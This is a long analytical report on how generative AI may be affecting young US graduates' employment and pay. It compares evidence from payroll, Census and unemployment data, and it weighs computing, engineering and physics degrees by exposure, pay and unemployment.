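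ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical US firms and employ more people in exposed occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the difference was only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. The two sources agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where young people's employment grew much faster in the exposed jobs according to the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of this difference. For now, the payroll result is fairly solid for the office industries that hire many computing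 graduates, but much less solid for the country as a whole.

Government records show a similar decline. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used data that match employees to employers to compare industries within states by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state combinations, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. Again, the main cause was fewer hires. By early 2025 hiring had largely recovered as a share of employment, but the workforce was smaller. For example, an industry that used to employ 100 young people and hire 40 a year has about the same hiring rate if it now employs 88 and hires 35.

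Tucker scored exposure by industry rather than by job, so a receptionist at a software company counts as highly exposed, while a programmer at a hospital may not. This probably hides some of the difference between jobs with high and low exposure.

### Graduates of the most exposed majors

Neither of these datasets includes people's majors. Orr and colleagues, in a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, linked records of bachelor's degrees to records of employment and earnings, so they could follow graduates into any kind of work. In a study of occupations, a computer science graduate who takes a restaurant job appears only as a restaurant worker.

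The researchers scored each major by the jobs its graduates had taken in the past and sorted the majors into ten groups, from least to most exposed. They kept the groups fixed so that a major could not move to a less exposed group because its graduates took jobs in shops. The paper lists 142 majors that each had at least 1,000 graduates between 2018 and 2022, and the analysis also includes smaller fields and double majors (Hill, 2026, *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*). The most exposed majors include computer science, accounting, journalism and engineering, and the least exposed include nursing and education (Palmer, 2026, *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*).

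Orr and colleagues then compared successive graduating classes, with 2022 as the baseline. Relative to less exposed majors, the share of graduates from the most exposed tenth of majors who had a job in the quarter after graduation fell by five percentage points, and initial earnings fell by 13 percent. Any paid work during the quarter counts as having a job, even two weeks of waiting tables, so it makes sense that the damage is clearer in earnings. The paper compares the earnings loss to that of graduating into a large recession, though there was no recession at the time, as Gioino (2026) points out in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors are working retail*.

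About half of the earnings loss came from lower pay within the sectors that hire these graduates. The other half came from a shift between sectors, away from information and professional services and towards shops, hotels and restaurants. An invented example shows how large that shift might be. Suppose 80 percent of a class used to work in sectors paying $60,000 and 20 percent in sectors paying $35,000, for an average of $55,000. If about one graduate in seven moves to the lower-paid sectors, the shares become 66 and 34 percent and the average falls to $51,500. If pay in both groups of sectors also falls by 7 percent, the average drops to about $47,900, which is 13 percent below the original.

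Graduates can earn less within a sector even if no job's salary falls, since a software company might hire a graduate for its support desk instead of its development team. The evidence on salaries is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear relationship between exposure and the starting pay of young workers, although their figures leave out bonuses and shares. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that starting wages fell by 10.8 percent more in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure than in those at the 10th. In a government wage survey, the difference for all workers was 4.9 percent, with no detectable change in employment. So it isn't settled whether exposed graduates earn less because their jobs pay less or because they get worse jobs.

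The losses shrank with time after graduation. Graduates who entered the job market after ChatGPT's release also changed jobs more often, which would fit them taking a poor first job and then finding a better one. But those from the most exposed majors had not fully recovered by the end of the data. Palmer reports that the researchers don't yet have enough data to tell how long the losses last.

This gradual recovery may help explain why Eckhardt and Goldschlag found little sign of young computer science graduates leaving their field. Their survey covers people up to age 27, most of whom have had years to find a suitable job, while the largest losses in the Census data come in the first months.

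Employment also fell, though by less, in exposed groups beyond the few majors at the top. *Graduation Disruption* (McClure, 2026) plots the paper's data by major and finds that employment fell between 2022 and 2024 in every field whose exposure was more than one standard deviation above average. It also fell in some fields, such as intercultural and international studies, for reasons that probably have little to do with AI. McClure adds that these figures show changes in employment, not its level, and that computing graduates still earn more than graduates of most other majors.

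The Economist found a similar result in ten years of university surveys of what new graduates are doing. Between 2022 and 2024, the full-time employment rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points in the least exposed fifth of fields, while graduates in the most exposed fields did markedly worse. Civil engineering was in the least exposed fifth and computer engineering in the most exposed, so Palmer's description of engineering as highly exposed may not apply to every branch.

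### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Hill notes that earnings in the most exposed majors weakened before ChatGPT appeared, then fell substantially further. Frank and colleagues found similar timing in unemployment and argue that AI may not be the root cause. They used monthly unemployment insurance claims from 2015 to October 2025 to estimate unemployment risk in 22 broad occupation groups. People in exposed occupations usually have a much lower risk than others, but this advantage began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed occupations, risk rose before ChatGPT's release and levelled off soon after.

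However, unemployment insurance claims are a poor measure of how new graduates are doing. People who have never had a job usually can't claim, and a firm doesn't add to claims by ceasing to hire. Claims could therefore stay flat while graduates found it increasingly hard to get a first job, as the payroll and Census data suggest.

Frank and colleagues' other result is harder to explain by AI. In more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles, graduates from the class of 2021 onwards entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes, and the gap opened before ChatGPT existed. Something else must have started the decline, though the same cause did not necessarily keep it going for the next four years.

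One possible explanation for the decline is that firms hired heavily during the pandemic for work that people could do from home, and hiring has since returned to normal. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise by November 2022, and the other 17 took employment below its 2018–2019 level. Firms that had hired too many young people might well hire too few for a while, but more than three years is a long time for such a correction, and the gap was still widening in 2026.

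Tucker also found some changes in trend around the start of the pandemic. But when ChatGPT came out, hiring of young workers dropped abruptly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries, both for new positions and to replace people who had left.

This abruptness is weaker evidence for the AI explanation than it first seems, because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within three months. Firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve, but Frank and colleagues cite an experiment in which employers who saw evidence of AI's abilities raised their estimates of what it could automate without changing their hiring plans. AI is a more plausible cause of the widening gap in 2025 and 2026, when it could do far more, than of the sudden drop in early 2023.

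### Interest rates, remote work and education

If something other than AI caused the gap, the gap should shrink when researchers compare occupations that are similarly affected by that other factor. The table shows the results of such comparisons by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Each figure is the change in employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. These figures cover firms with records back to 2018.

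| What the comparison holds constant | Relative change (percentage points) | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11.2 |

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive to invest in projects that pay off years later, including much software. Frank and colleagues found that the shrinking advantage of exposed occupations followed the interest rate closely. Once they accounted for interest rates, exposure after ChatGPT's release explained almost no additional unemployment risk, though it had seemed to have a large effect before that adjustment.

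In the table, interest rates make no difference. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected software firms. Tucker's estimate is more informative. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment, or about 3 of the 12 percentage points, to changes in interest rates, and finds no evidence that they caused the rapid drop in hiring. Rates also stopped rising and then fell, while the gap in the payroll data kept growing. Interest rates probably account for some of the early decline but little of the later part.

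Remote work could hurt beginners because people are harder to train when their colleagues rarely meet them. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as their payroll data allowed and found that exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the conflicting results mainly to differences in the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements and classified people as junior by their role, while the payroll study used age.

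The payroll study also found slower employment growth for young people in exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Remote work can't easily explain this result. Elsewhere, the effects of remote work and AI are difficult to separate because firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

Of the three controls, education makes the most difference. Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap, and with all three controls the true figure could be anywhere from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 3. The smaller estimate is better if graduates of the pandemic years learned less, or if demand for graduates fell for a reason unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. If firms need fewer graduates for that reason, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect from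 the estimate.

In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35 percent of workers are graduates. Exposure and education therefore overlap so much that it is hard to tell from the data which of these readings is right. But the gap also appears among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, and a problem that affected only graduates could not have caused it there.

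### Weak hiring in general

The Economist reports that advertisements for senior jobs fell as sharply as those for junior jobs, and that the fall began before ChatGPT. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) argues that this is evidence against AI replacing beginners in particular, because firms would then be expected to advertise fewer junior jobs but about as many senior ones.

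The same percentage cut in hiring can reduce employment much more in one group than in another. Suppose a firm has 100 experienced developers and 20 young ones. Each year ten people leave or age out of each group, and the firm hires ten into each. If it cuts hiring in both groups by 30 percent for a year, it ends up with 97 experienced developers and 17 young ones, falls of 3 and 15 percent. Any cause that reduced hiring in exposed occupations would therefore hurt young people most, so the lack of a gap among experienced workers is weaker evidence for AI than it appears.

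*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, attributes much of young graduates' difficulty to a low hiring rate across the economy. It finds no large losses due to AI in high-tech industries. EPI also notes that underemployment among recent graduates has risen only slightly in three years and is lower than in 2017. Gioino puts the underemployment rate at 42 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

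A general slump could also create a gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people usually start them at 22 or later, while many people in less exposed jobs started at 18. A hiring freeze would therefore reduce the number of 22- to 25-year-olds more in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds, which counts against this explanation, though that sample is smaller and more erratic.

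The Census study of majors avoids this problem because everyone in it has just finished a bachelor's degree, so a slump that hit all new graduates equally would leave no difference between majors. It can't rule out a slump in the industries that hire from exposed majors. Software firms hired many people during the pandemic, and the correction would have hurt computer science graduates even without ChatGPT. The payroll study offers some reassurance, because its results barely changed when the researchers left out computing occupations and changed only slightly when they left out technology firms.

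Unemployment figures show much less harm to workers. EIG (2025), the think tank where Eckhardt and Goldschlag work, found that unemployment among the most exposed fifth of workers rose by 0.30 percentage points between 2022 and early 2025, and rose faster among the least exposed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, when that year's class was looking for work. Their unemployment was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one didn't change this.

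These results conflict with the Census findings less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to write software but works in a shop counts as employed. Averaging over all graduates also dilutes the effect. If the most exposed majors made up a tenth of all graduates, a five-point fall in their employment rate would lower the average by only half a point, which a household survey could easily miss. But Fairlie and Wu's results rule out the more dramatic predictions for the class of 2026.

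### Evidence from people who use AI

Most of these studies infer AI's effect from exposure scores, and Yin and colleagues showed that the estimates can change with the rater. The payroll study's results were similar under five other exposure measures. Researchers can also measure AI use directly. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links Danish surveys about chatbots to administrative records. Frank and colleagues summarise a second round of Danish data, in which nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that supported them, with no measurable effect on earnings. The difference in earnings between users and non-users existed before ChatGPT.

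The Danish results are good evidence that using a chatbot hasn't changed most employees' pay. They are much weaker evidence about graduates whom firms never hired, because a comparison of users with non-users includes only people who have jobs. Denmark's labour market also differs from that of the United States, but Frank and colleagues cite American research with similar results, including an analysis of job advertisements that found no reduction in hiring where AI adoption was highest. The payroll study found the opposite when it compared states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs fell about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where people use it least. States with heavy use also have many technology firms, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others.

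Across the whole economy, the college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, according to a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). If these figures are differences in logarithms, as is usual, graduates' pay advantage fell from about 87 to 78 percent. Wage growth also slowed more in exposed occupations. This is consistent with AI reducing demand for graduates, but equally consistent with any other fall in demand for educated workers.

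### How much AI explains

The best-supported finding is that young people in exposed US fields have had a harder time starting their careers since 2022, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. This pattern appears in payrolls, government records and surveys of graduates, which have different flaws. How much harder it has been is less certain, especially outside office industries, and nobody has shown that AI has caused a general loss of jobs.

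AI probably caused part of the decline. The gap grew as AI improved, it is largest where people use AI to automate work, and no single alternative fits all the evidence. *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates* (Smith, Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) also concludes that AI has reduced demand for jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently than people. Hill considers it increasingly likely that AI is making things worse for people early in their careers, but says it is unresolved how much of the damage AI has caused.

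A more precise answer would require comparing two otherwise similar groups of firms, one of which adopted AI for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. But firms that adopt AI early tend to differ in other ways, and a firm that hasn't adopted it may still stop hiring because it expects to. For students, the cause affects how long the problem is likely to last. Hiring should recover as interest rates fall if high rates caused the drop, but it may keep falling as AI improves if AI is doing the work.

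## Computing, engineering and physics degrees compared

In 2024, computer engineering and computer science had the two highest starting salaries of any US major, but also the second and fifth highest unemployment rates. Most other engineering graduates started on somewhat less, but few were unemployed in the 2023 data. Physics graduates had high unemployment without the high starting pay. Exposure to AI explains only part of this pattern.

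### The jobs these degrees lead to

Computing jobs are the most exposed of the broad occupational groups. Frank and colleagues average the scores of the detailed occupations in each of 22 groups and get 0.741 for computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 0.069 for construction and extraction. But jobs within a group can differ a lot. On Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, programmers score more than twice as high as computing jobs as a whole. Employers use job titles loosely, though, so a job's exposure probably depends less on its title than on how much of the week is spent writing code to someone else's specification.

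BLS publishes four exposure categories beside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. They are convenient for looking up a single job but less helpful for choosing between technical jobs. Most technical jobs involve a lot of desk work and probably rank in the upper half of all occupations for exposure, and four categories can't show small differences between them. The same projected growth rate can also mean different numbers of new jobs. Growth of 5 percent over ten years adds 50,000 jobs to an occupation of a million people but only 1,000 to an occupation of 20,000, and neither figure separates jobs for beginners from jobs for people with experience.

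Technical graduates may find it more useful to ask which duties need a person to be present. The table roughly divides the duties of ten jobs this way, though duties vary between employers.

| Job | Typical work on a screen | Typical work at a site, plant or bench |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Writing and correcting code to a specification | Almost none |
| Software developer | Designing, writing and testing programs | Little, apart from meeting users |
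| Data scientist | Cleaning data, fitting models, writing reports | Little, apart from finding out how people collected the data |
| Computer hardware engineer | Circuit layout, simulation | Testing prototypes |
| Electrical engineer | Circuit calculations, drawings | Testing and starting up equipment |
| Mechanical engineer | Computer-aided design, stress calculations | Building prototypes, investigating failures |
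| Chemical engineer | Process simulation, safety documents | Running trials, finding faults in a plant |
| Industrial engineer | Scheduling, cost and data analysis | Observing production lines |
| Civil engineer | Design, estimates, reports | Inspecting sites, testing soil |
| Physicist | Theory, simulation, data analysis | Building and repairing instruments |

Language models and coding agents can already do much of the work in the middle column. The work in the right column still mostly needs people, because robots are expensive and work poorly in unfamiliar places. Seven of the ten jobs include a substantial amount of both kinds of work, so two people with the same title can have very different exposure.

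### What the New York Fed measures

The standard source for comparing majors is *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Its latest table by major came out in February 2026 but uses census survey data for 2024, so it describes the job market before the coding agents of 2025 and 2026.

The New York Fed (2026) calculates unemployment and underemployment rates for graduates aged 22 to 27, including those with higher degrees. A job counts as a graduate job if at least half the people doing it say it requires a bachelor's degree. The pay figures are medians for full-time workers whose highest degree is a bachelor's, aged 22 to 27 for early-career pay and 35 to 45 for mid-career pay. All the figures exclude current students.

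The table below combines early-career pay from AcademicJobs' *Top Earning College Majors US 2026* with mid-career pay from Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The Highest and Lowest Paying College Majors*. Both sites took their figures from the New York Fed's 2024 data.

| Degree | Early-career pay | Mid-career pay | Mid-career pay as a multiple of early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer engineering | $90,000 | $131,000 | 1.46 |
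| Computer science | $87,000 | $120,000 | 1.38 |
| Chemical engineering | $85,000 | $135,000 | 1.59 |
| Aerospace engineering | $85,000 | $130,000 | 1.53 |
| Industrial engineering | $83,000 | $100,000 | 1.20 |
| Electrical engineering | $82,000 | $123,000 | 1.50 |

Mid-career pay was $120,000 for mechanical engineering, $115,000 for civil engineering, $105,000 for physics and $100,000 for information systems. In the previous release, based on 2023 data, early-career pay was $70,000 for physics and $71,000 to $76,000 for civil, mechanical and aerospace engineering, according to SMU's *Which Majors Lead to Six-Figure Salaries?* (2025).

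Computing graduates' pay lead is largest at the start of their careers. By mid-career, computer science graduates earn less than chemical, aerospace and electrical engineering graduates. But the early-career and mid-career figures cover different people. Those aged 35 to 45 in 2024 mostly graduated between 2001 and 2011, when far fewer students took computing degrees, so their pay is a poor guide to what anyone starting now will earn by mid-career.

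The median pay figures also exclude people with graduate degrees. Brodsky (2026), in *Investing in your future*, reports that this group makes up between a third and nearly half of people with the best-paid computing and engineering degrees. The unemployment rates, however, include young graduates with a master's.

### High unemployment with low underemployment

CBS News' *These college majors have the highest earning potential and lowest unemployment rates* gives recent computer science graduates an unemployment rate of 7 percent and an underemployment rate of 19 percent. If underemployment is taken as a share of those who have jobs, then out of every 100 graduates who want to work, 7 are unemployed, about 18 (19 percent of the other 93) have jobs that don't usually need a degree, and 75 have jobs that usually do.

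The table does the same for other groups. The 2023 rates come from National University's *Ranking The Best College Degrees for Employment in 2026*, whose figures match the earlier release despite the 2026 in its title. The last row uses the overall rates from *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), a November news report.

| Out of 100 recent graduates | Unemployed | In jobs that don't usually need a degree | In graduate jobs |
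|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, 2024 | 7.0 | 17.7 | 75.3 |
| Computer science, 2023 | 6.1 | 15.5 | 78.5 |
| Civil engineering, 2023 | 1.1 | 19.9 | 79.0 |
| Aerospace engineering, 2023 | 1.4 | 18.6 | 80.0 |
| All majors, 2026 | 5.2 | 40.3 | 54.5 |

In 2023, computer science and civil engineering graduates were almost equally likely to have a graduate job, at about four in five. Among the rest, nearly all the civil engineers had some other job, while more than a quarter of the computer scientists had none. Ranking the two degrees by unemployment alone therefore makes them look much further apart than they were.

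One likely reason is that computing graduates can wait for a better-paid job, or think they can. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate*, quotes Daniel Zhao, chief economist at the job site Glassdoor, as saying that many are willing to wait because technology pays so much better than other industries. For example, a graduate might choose between taking a shop job at $40,000 now and waiting six months for a software job at $87,000. Waiting costs $20,000 in lost pay, which the higher salary makes up in a little over five months. This makes sense if the software job eventually comes and the graduate has savings or parents to live on. If hiring doesn't recover, the graduate may have to take a shop job anyway after six months without pay.

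Some computer science graduates may already have given up waiting for a job that uses their degree, since both unemployment and underemployment among them rose between 2023 and 2024. This would fit Orr and colleagues' finding that new graduates of highly exposed majors have shifted towards jobs in shops, hotels and restaurants.

Comparisons between computing graduates and graduates in general are less reliable than they look. *Highest-Paying College Degrees In 2026* (Farrington, 2026) compares computing's rates of 7.0 and 7.8 percent with an average of 5.2 percent for recent graduates. The rates by major come from the 2024 American Community Survey, while the average comes from a smaller monthly survey in 2026, so part of the gap could be due to the different survey or year. Comparing majors within one release is safer because their rates come from the same survey and year.

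### Why the physics rate keeps moving

The unemployment rate for physics graduates was above 6 percent in the 2024 release, according to the magazine Money. It rose to 7.8 percent in the next release, the second-highest rate after anthropology in a ranking by the workplace news site Allwork.Space. In the 2024 data it was 6.6 percent, according to Skinner, writing for the innovation policy organisation SSTI. A student who saw only the 7.8 percent figure might conclude that physics had become one of the riskiest degrees, and a year later that it was recovering.

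Sampling error could explain all of this movement. The table by major uses a single year of the survey and excludes current students, which removes the many young physics graduates studying for a doctorate. If 300 physics graduates were left in the sample, an unemployment rate of 7 percent would have a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.9 points either way. The margin for a change between two years would be about 4.1 points, more than three times the fall from 7.8 to 6.6 percent. Physics unemployment has been close to 7 percent in three releases in a row, so it seems high, but there is no good evidence that it has been rising or falling.

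Aerospace engineering is a more extreme case. Its unemployment rate was also above 6 percent in the 2024 release, then fell to 1.4 percent. Chance could explain a fall that large if there were 100 respondents, but not if there were 300. Aerospace hiring may have improved. Still, in a table of 73 majors, a few rates will change by several points each year by chance, and those are the changes that get reported in headlines.

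Computer science is a much bigger major, so its rate is steadier. Even so, with 5,000 respondents, the rise from 6.1 to 7.0 percent would be just small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that young people's prospects in computing have worsened comes mainly from the payroll and Census studies, which are far larger.

### Computer science, computer engineering and information systems

Computer science degrees teach programming, algorithms and the theory of computation, and lead mainly to software jobs. This is the degree that all the exposure measures place near the top: capability ratings, records of AI use and Goldman Sachs' displacement scores. AI also performs better on real software projects than on work in any engineering field.

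Frank and colleagues find no further rise in computing's unemployment risk nationally after ChatGPT's release, but they do find one in a few states, including California and Washington. Many of the largest technology firms are based in those two states, so the national average could hide an effect of AI there. A correction after the pandemic hiring boom would be concentrated there too, though, and Frank and colleagues say only that the timing doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

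Computer engineering adds circuits, processors and the software that runs directly on them. So far, this hardware training hasn't protected graduates from unemployment. Ngo (2026), in *US's computer engineering grads post second-highest unemployment rate*, puts their unemployment rate at 7.8 percent, just below anthropology's 7.9. The year before, it was 7.5 percent, which was also higher than the computer science rate. The gap between the two degrees may be partly chance, but there is no sign of an advantage for computer engineering. Many of its graduates probably compete for the same software jobs as computer scientists. If so, hardware training protects them only when they use it at work, for example by testing prototypes at a chip company.

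Information systems is about how organisations use databases, networks and business software. There is little evidence in the figures that it is a safer choice than other computing degrees. It had the ninth highest unemployment of any major in the 2023 data, and its mid-career pay is $20,000 below that of computer science. Its graduates are natural candidates for jobs such as data warehousing specialist and business intelligence analyst, the two most exposed occupations in Steele and Cruz's index. These jobs have some protection because they depend on knowing how a particular company works, and current AI often struggles with context that nobody has written down. New graduates don't have that knowledge yet either, so it protects people already in the job more than applicants.

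### Engineering on site and on a screen

In the 2023 data, the two engineering fields closest to computing and data analysis had the highest unemployment, with computer engineering at 7.5 percent and industrial engineering at 4.6 percent. The news site The College Fix reports rates of 2.4 percent or lower for the other engineering fields it lists. This is consistent with site work and hardware protecting engineers from AI, or from anything else that hurts hiring for office jobs.

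Industrial engineers plan how factories, warehouses and hospitals use people, machines and materials. Some spend much of their time beside a production line, while others analyse data all day. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a new graduate in industrial and systems engineering from Georgia Tech, a leading engineering university, who made about 450 applications, had about 19 interviews and got no offers. One person's search can't show how common this is, but the applications were for entry-level data analyst jobs, where an engineer competes with graduates in computing, statistics and economics for highly exposed work. Industrial engineering has low underemployment and a good starting salary, but it has the lowest mid-career pay of the six degrees in the pay table, so it may turn out to be a worse choice than the first two figures suggest.

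Civil engineering has the clearest protection against automation, because it involves site work and many designs need a licensed engineer's approval. A civil engineer who only produces calculations and drawings for someone else to sign has little of this protection.

Chemical, mechanical and electrical engineers are less likely to need a licence if they work for a manufacturer. Their protection from automation comes from working with physical equipment. A chemical engineer may have to find out why a reactor that works in simulation produces the wrong mixture in the plant, and an electrical engineer may have to make a substation work with components from four suppliers. Each degree also leads to some jobs that consist almost entirely of simulation or computer-aided design, and these are much less protected.

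Screen work can't fully explain unemployment, though. Mechanical and electrical engineers also do a lot of design work on computers, and their unemployment in 2023 was low. AI was still poor at engineering drawings then, and software firms were cutting back after hiring too many people during the pandemic, while manufacturers had no comparable boom in office hiring to reverse. Low unemployment in 2023 therefore shows that engineers avoided the technology slump, but not how they will do once AI is as good at design as it is at code.

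There is already some evidence that engineering isn't safe. Frank and colleagues list architecture and engineering among the groups with large increases in unemployment risk between 2022 and 2025. As in computing, the increase began before ChatGPT was released, so AI may have had little to do with it, but whatever the cause, having an engineering job didn't protect people from it. Cheaper design also probably creates less new work than cheaper programming does. Civil engineering depends on public budgets and the construction cycle as well, so a student who chooses it over computing because of AI could graduate during a construction slump.

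### Physics in the laboratory and at the desk

Exposure is harder to estimate for a physics degree because it doesn't lead to one main job. Few of the jobs open to someone with only a bachelor's have "physicist" in the title, so an exposure score for physicists is a poor guide for most people with the degree.

The unemployment rate covers only graduates who are in the labour market. If 50 of 100 physics graduates are studying for a doctorate and the other 50 are in the labour market, an unemployment rate of 6.6 percent means that about three of the 100 are looking for work. If 15 of 100 computer science graduates are studying and the rest are in the labour market, a rate of 7.0 percent means about six. These shares are invented, but whenever a larger share of physics graduates stays at university, the published rates make physics look worse relative to computer science than it would if the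 whole graduating class were counted. However, a doctorate can merely postpone the problem of finding a job.

The pay figures have a similar gap. Physics's mid-career median of $105,000 covers only people who stopped at a bachelor's degree, which leaves out nearly all research physicists. That median is $15,000 below the one for computer science but $5,000 above those for industrial engineering and information systems.

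Experimental physics offers much the same protection as hardware engineering. Students learn to align lasers, build electronics, work with vacuum systems and find out why a measurement is wrong. These skills are useful in laboratories and at companies that make chips, sensors and medical equipment. Experimental physicists also spend long periods analysing data on a computer, so the protection is only partial. It is weakest for people who only analyse data from a large experiment.

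Theoretical and computational training is more exposed, because AI can already do much of the calculation. In research, this affects only the minority of graduates who stay. Most of the rest will look for work in software, data science and finance, where they will compete with computing graduates, who usually know more about building software, at a time when firms are hiring fewer beginners. Firms used to be willing to hire theorists for their broad mathematical training and teach them the rest. The fall in hiring of young people suggests that firms have become less willing to do this. If so, theorists could lose more than computer scientists.

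Mathematics graduates had an unemployment rate of 3.75 percent in the 2023 data, about half the rate for physics graduates, even though their training is also abstract and they also often work in computing or finance. This makes it doubtful that employers have simply stopped wanting people with strong mathematical skills. The comparison is imperfect because mathematics is a more common degree and has other routes into work, including school teaching and insurance.

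### How the ranking depends on the weights

On almost every indicator, computing has higher exposure and unemployment than most engineering fields, and both have far better pay and chances of a graduate job than the average degree. The disagreement is over how to combine these facts. Encoura's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* scored 70 majors from 1 to 10 on unemployment, underemployment and early pay, using the 2023 data, and added the scores. A higher score is better in every column. The table's last column leaves out unemployment.

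| Degree | Unemployment | Underemployment | Early pay | Total | Total without unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical engineering | 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 | 20 |
| Mechanical engineering | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 | 19 |
| Aerospace engineering | 9 | 9 | 10 | 28 | 19 |
| Civil engineering | 10 | 9 | 9 | 28 | 18 |
| Electrical engineering | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 | 19 |
| Industrial engineering | 3 | 10 | 10 | 23 | 20 |
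| Computer science | 2 | 10 | 10 | 22 | 20 |
| Computer engineering | 1 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 20 |

Civil engineering scores six points higher than computer science in Encoura's total, but two points lower without the unemployment score. Encoura's scoring exaggerates the difference in unemployment by turning a gap of five percentage points into eight points out of ten. National University's combined score puts computer science very slightly ahead, at 71.45 to 71.27. Physics is in neither Encoura's top fifteen nor its bottom fifteen.

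In the 2023 figures, computer science graduates' higher early pay made up for their five-point higher unemployment rate, at least on average. Multiplying early pay by the share of graduates with a job gives a crude expected salary of about $75,000 for computer science and between $70,000 and $75,000 for civil engineering. A cautious student could still reasonably prefer civil engineering, even if its expected salary were a few thousand dollars lower, because a higher average does little to help a graduate who has a student loan and no job.

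Starting pay in computing has also kept rising. Between the 2023 and 2024 data, the median rose from $80,000 to $87,000 in computer science and from $80,000 to $90,000 in computer engineering. This may mean that employers still value the skills, but the median could also have risen because the worst-paid jobs disappeared. If five graduates earn $60,000, $70,000, $80,000, $90,000 and $100,000, the median is $80,000. If the lowest-paid graduate loses the job, the median of the other four is $85,000, although nobody's pay rose. Frank and colleagues offer somewhat better evidence. Among graduates who entered highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, those who had taken more exposed courses started on higher pay. That suggests computing skills are still worth having for graduates who find jobs in these occupations, though the salaries are a model's estimates, and the most able students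 may simply choose those courses.

These rankings are fragile. Electrical engineering ranked above computer engineering in 2023 and below it a year later, though what the two degrees teach hadn't changed. In 2023, electrical engineering had early-career pay of $78,000 and unemployment of at most 2.4 percent, for an expected salary of at least $76,000. Computer engineering had higher pay, at $80,000, but 7.5 percent unemployment, which lowered its expected salary to $74,000. A year later, computer engineering's expected salary was about $83,000. Electrical engineering's was lower, because its median pay was only $82,000 even before accounting for unemployment.

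## Technical skills that are harder to automate

Students who have already chosen a degree can still choose which skills to practise. In the 2023 exposure scores, jobs that rely on programming and writing were more exposed, and jobs that rely on science and critical thinking were less exposed. AI's progress since then supports the result for programming and writing but weakens the result for science and critical thinking.

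### Skills in the 2023 scores

O*NET rates how important various basic skills are to each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues took ten of these skills plus programming and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. They then fitted a regression, which estimates how exposure varies with each skill among jobs that are alike on the others:

exposure = c + b₁k₁ + b₂k₂ + … + b₁₁k₁₁

Here kⱼ is the importance of skill j in an occupation, bⱼ is that skill's coefficient, and c is a constant. The table shows eight of the eleven coefficients, based on the human ratings.

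| Skill | α (chat window alone) | β (extra software at half weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Writing | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Active listening | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Speaking | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Critical thinking | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Science | −0.11 | −0.23 |

If programming has an importance of 0.7 in one job and 0.2 in another, and the jobs are otherwise the same, the predicted β is 0.31 higher for the first job.

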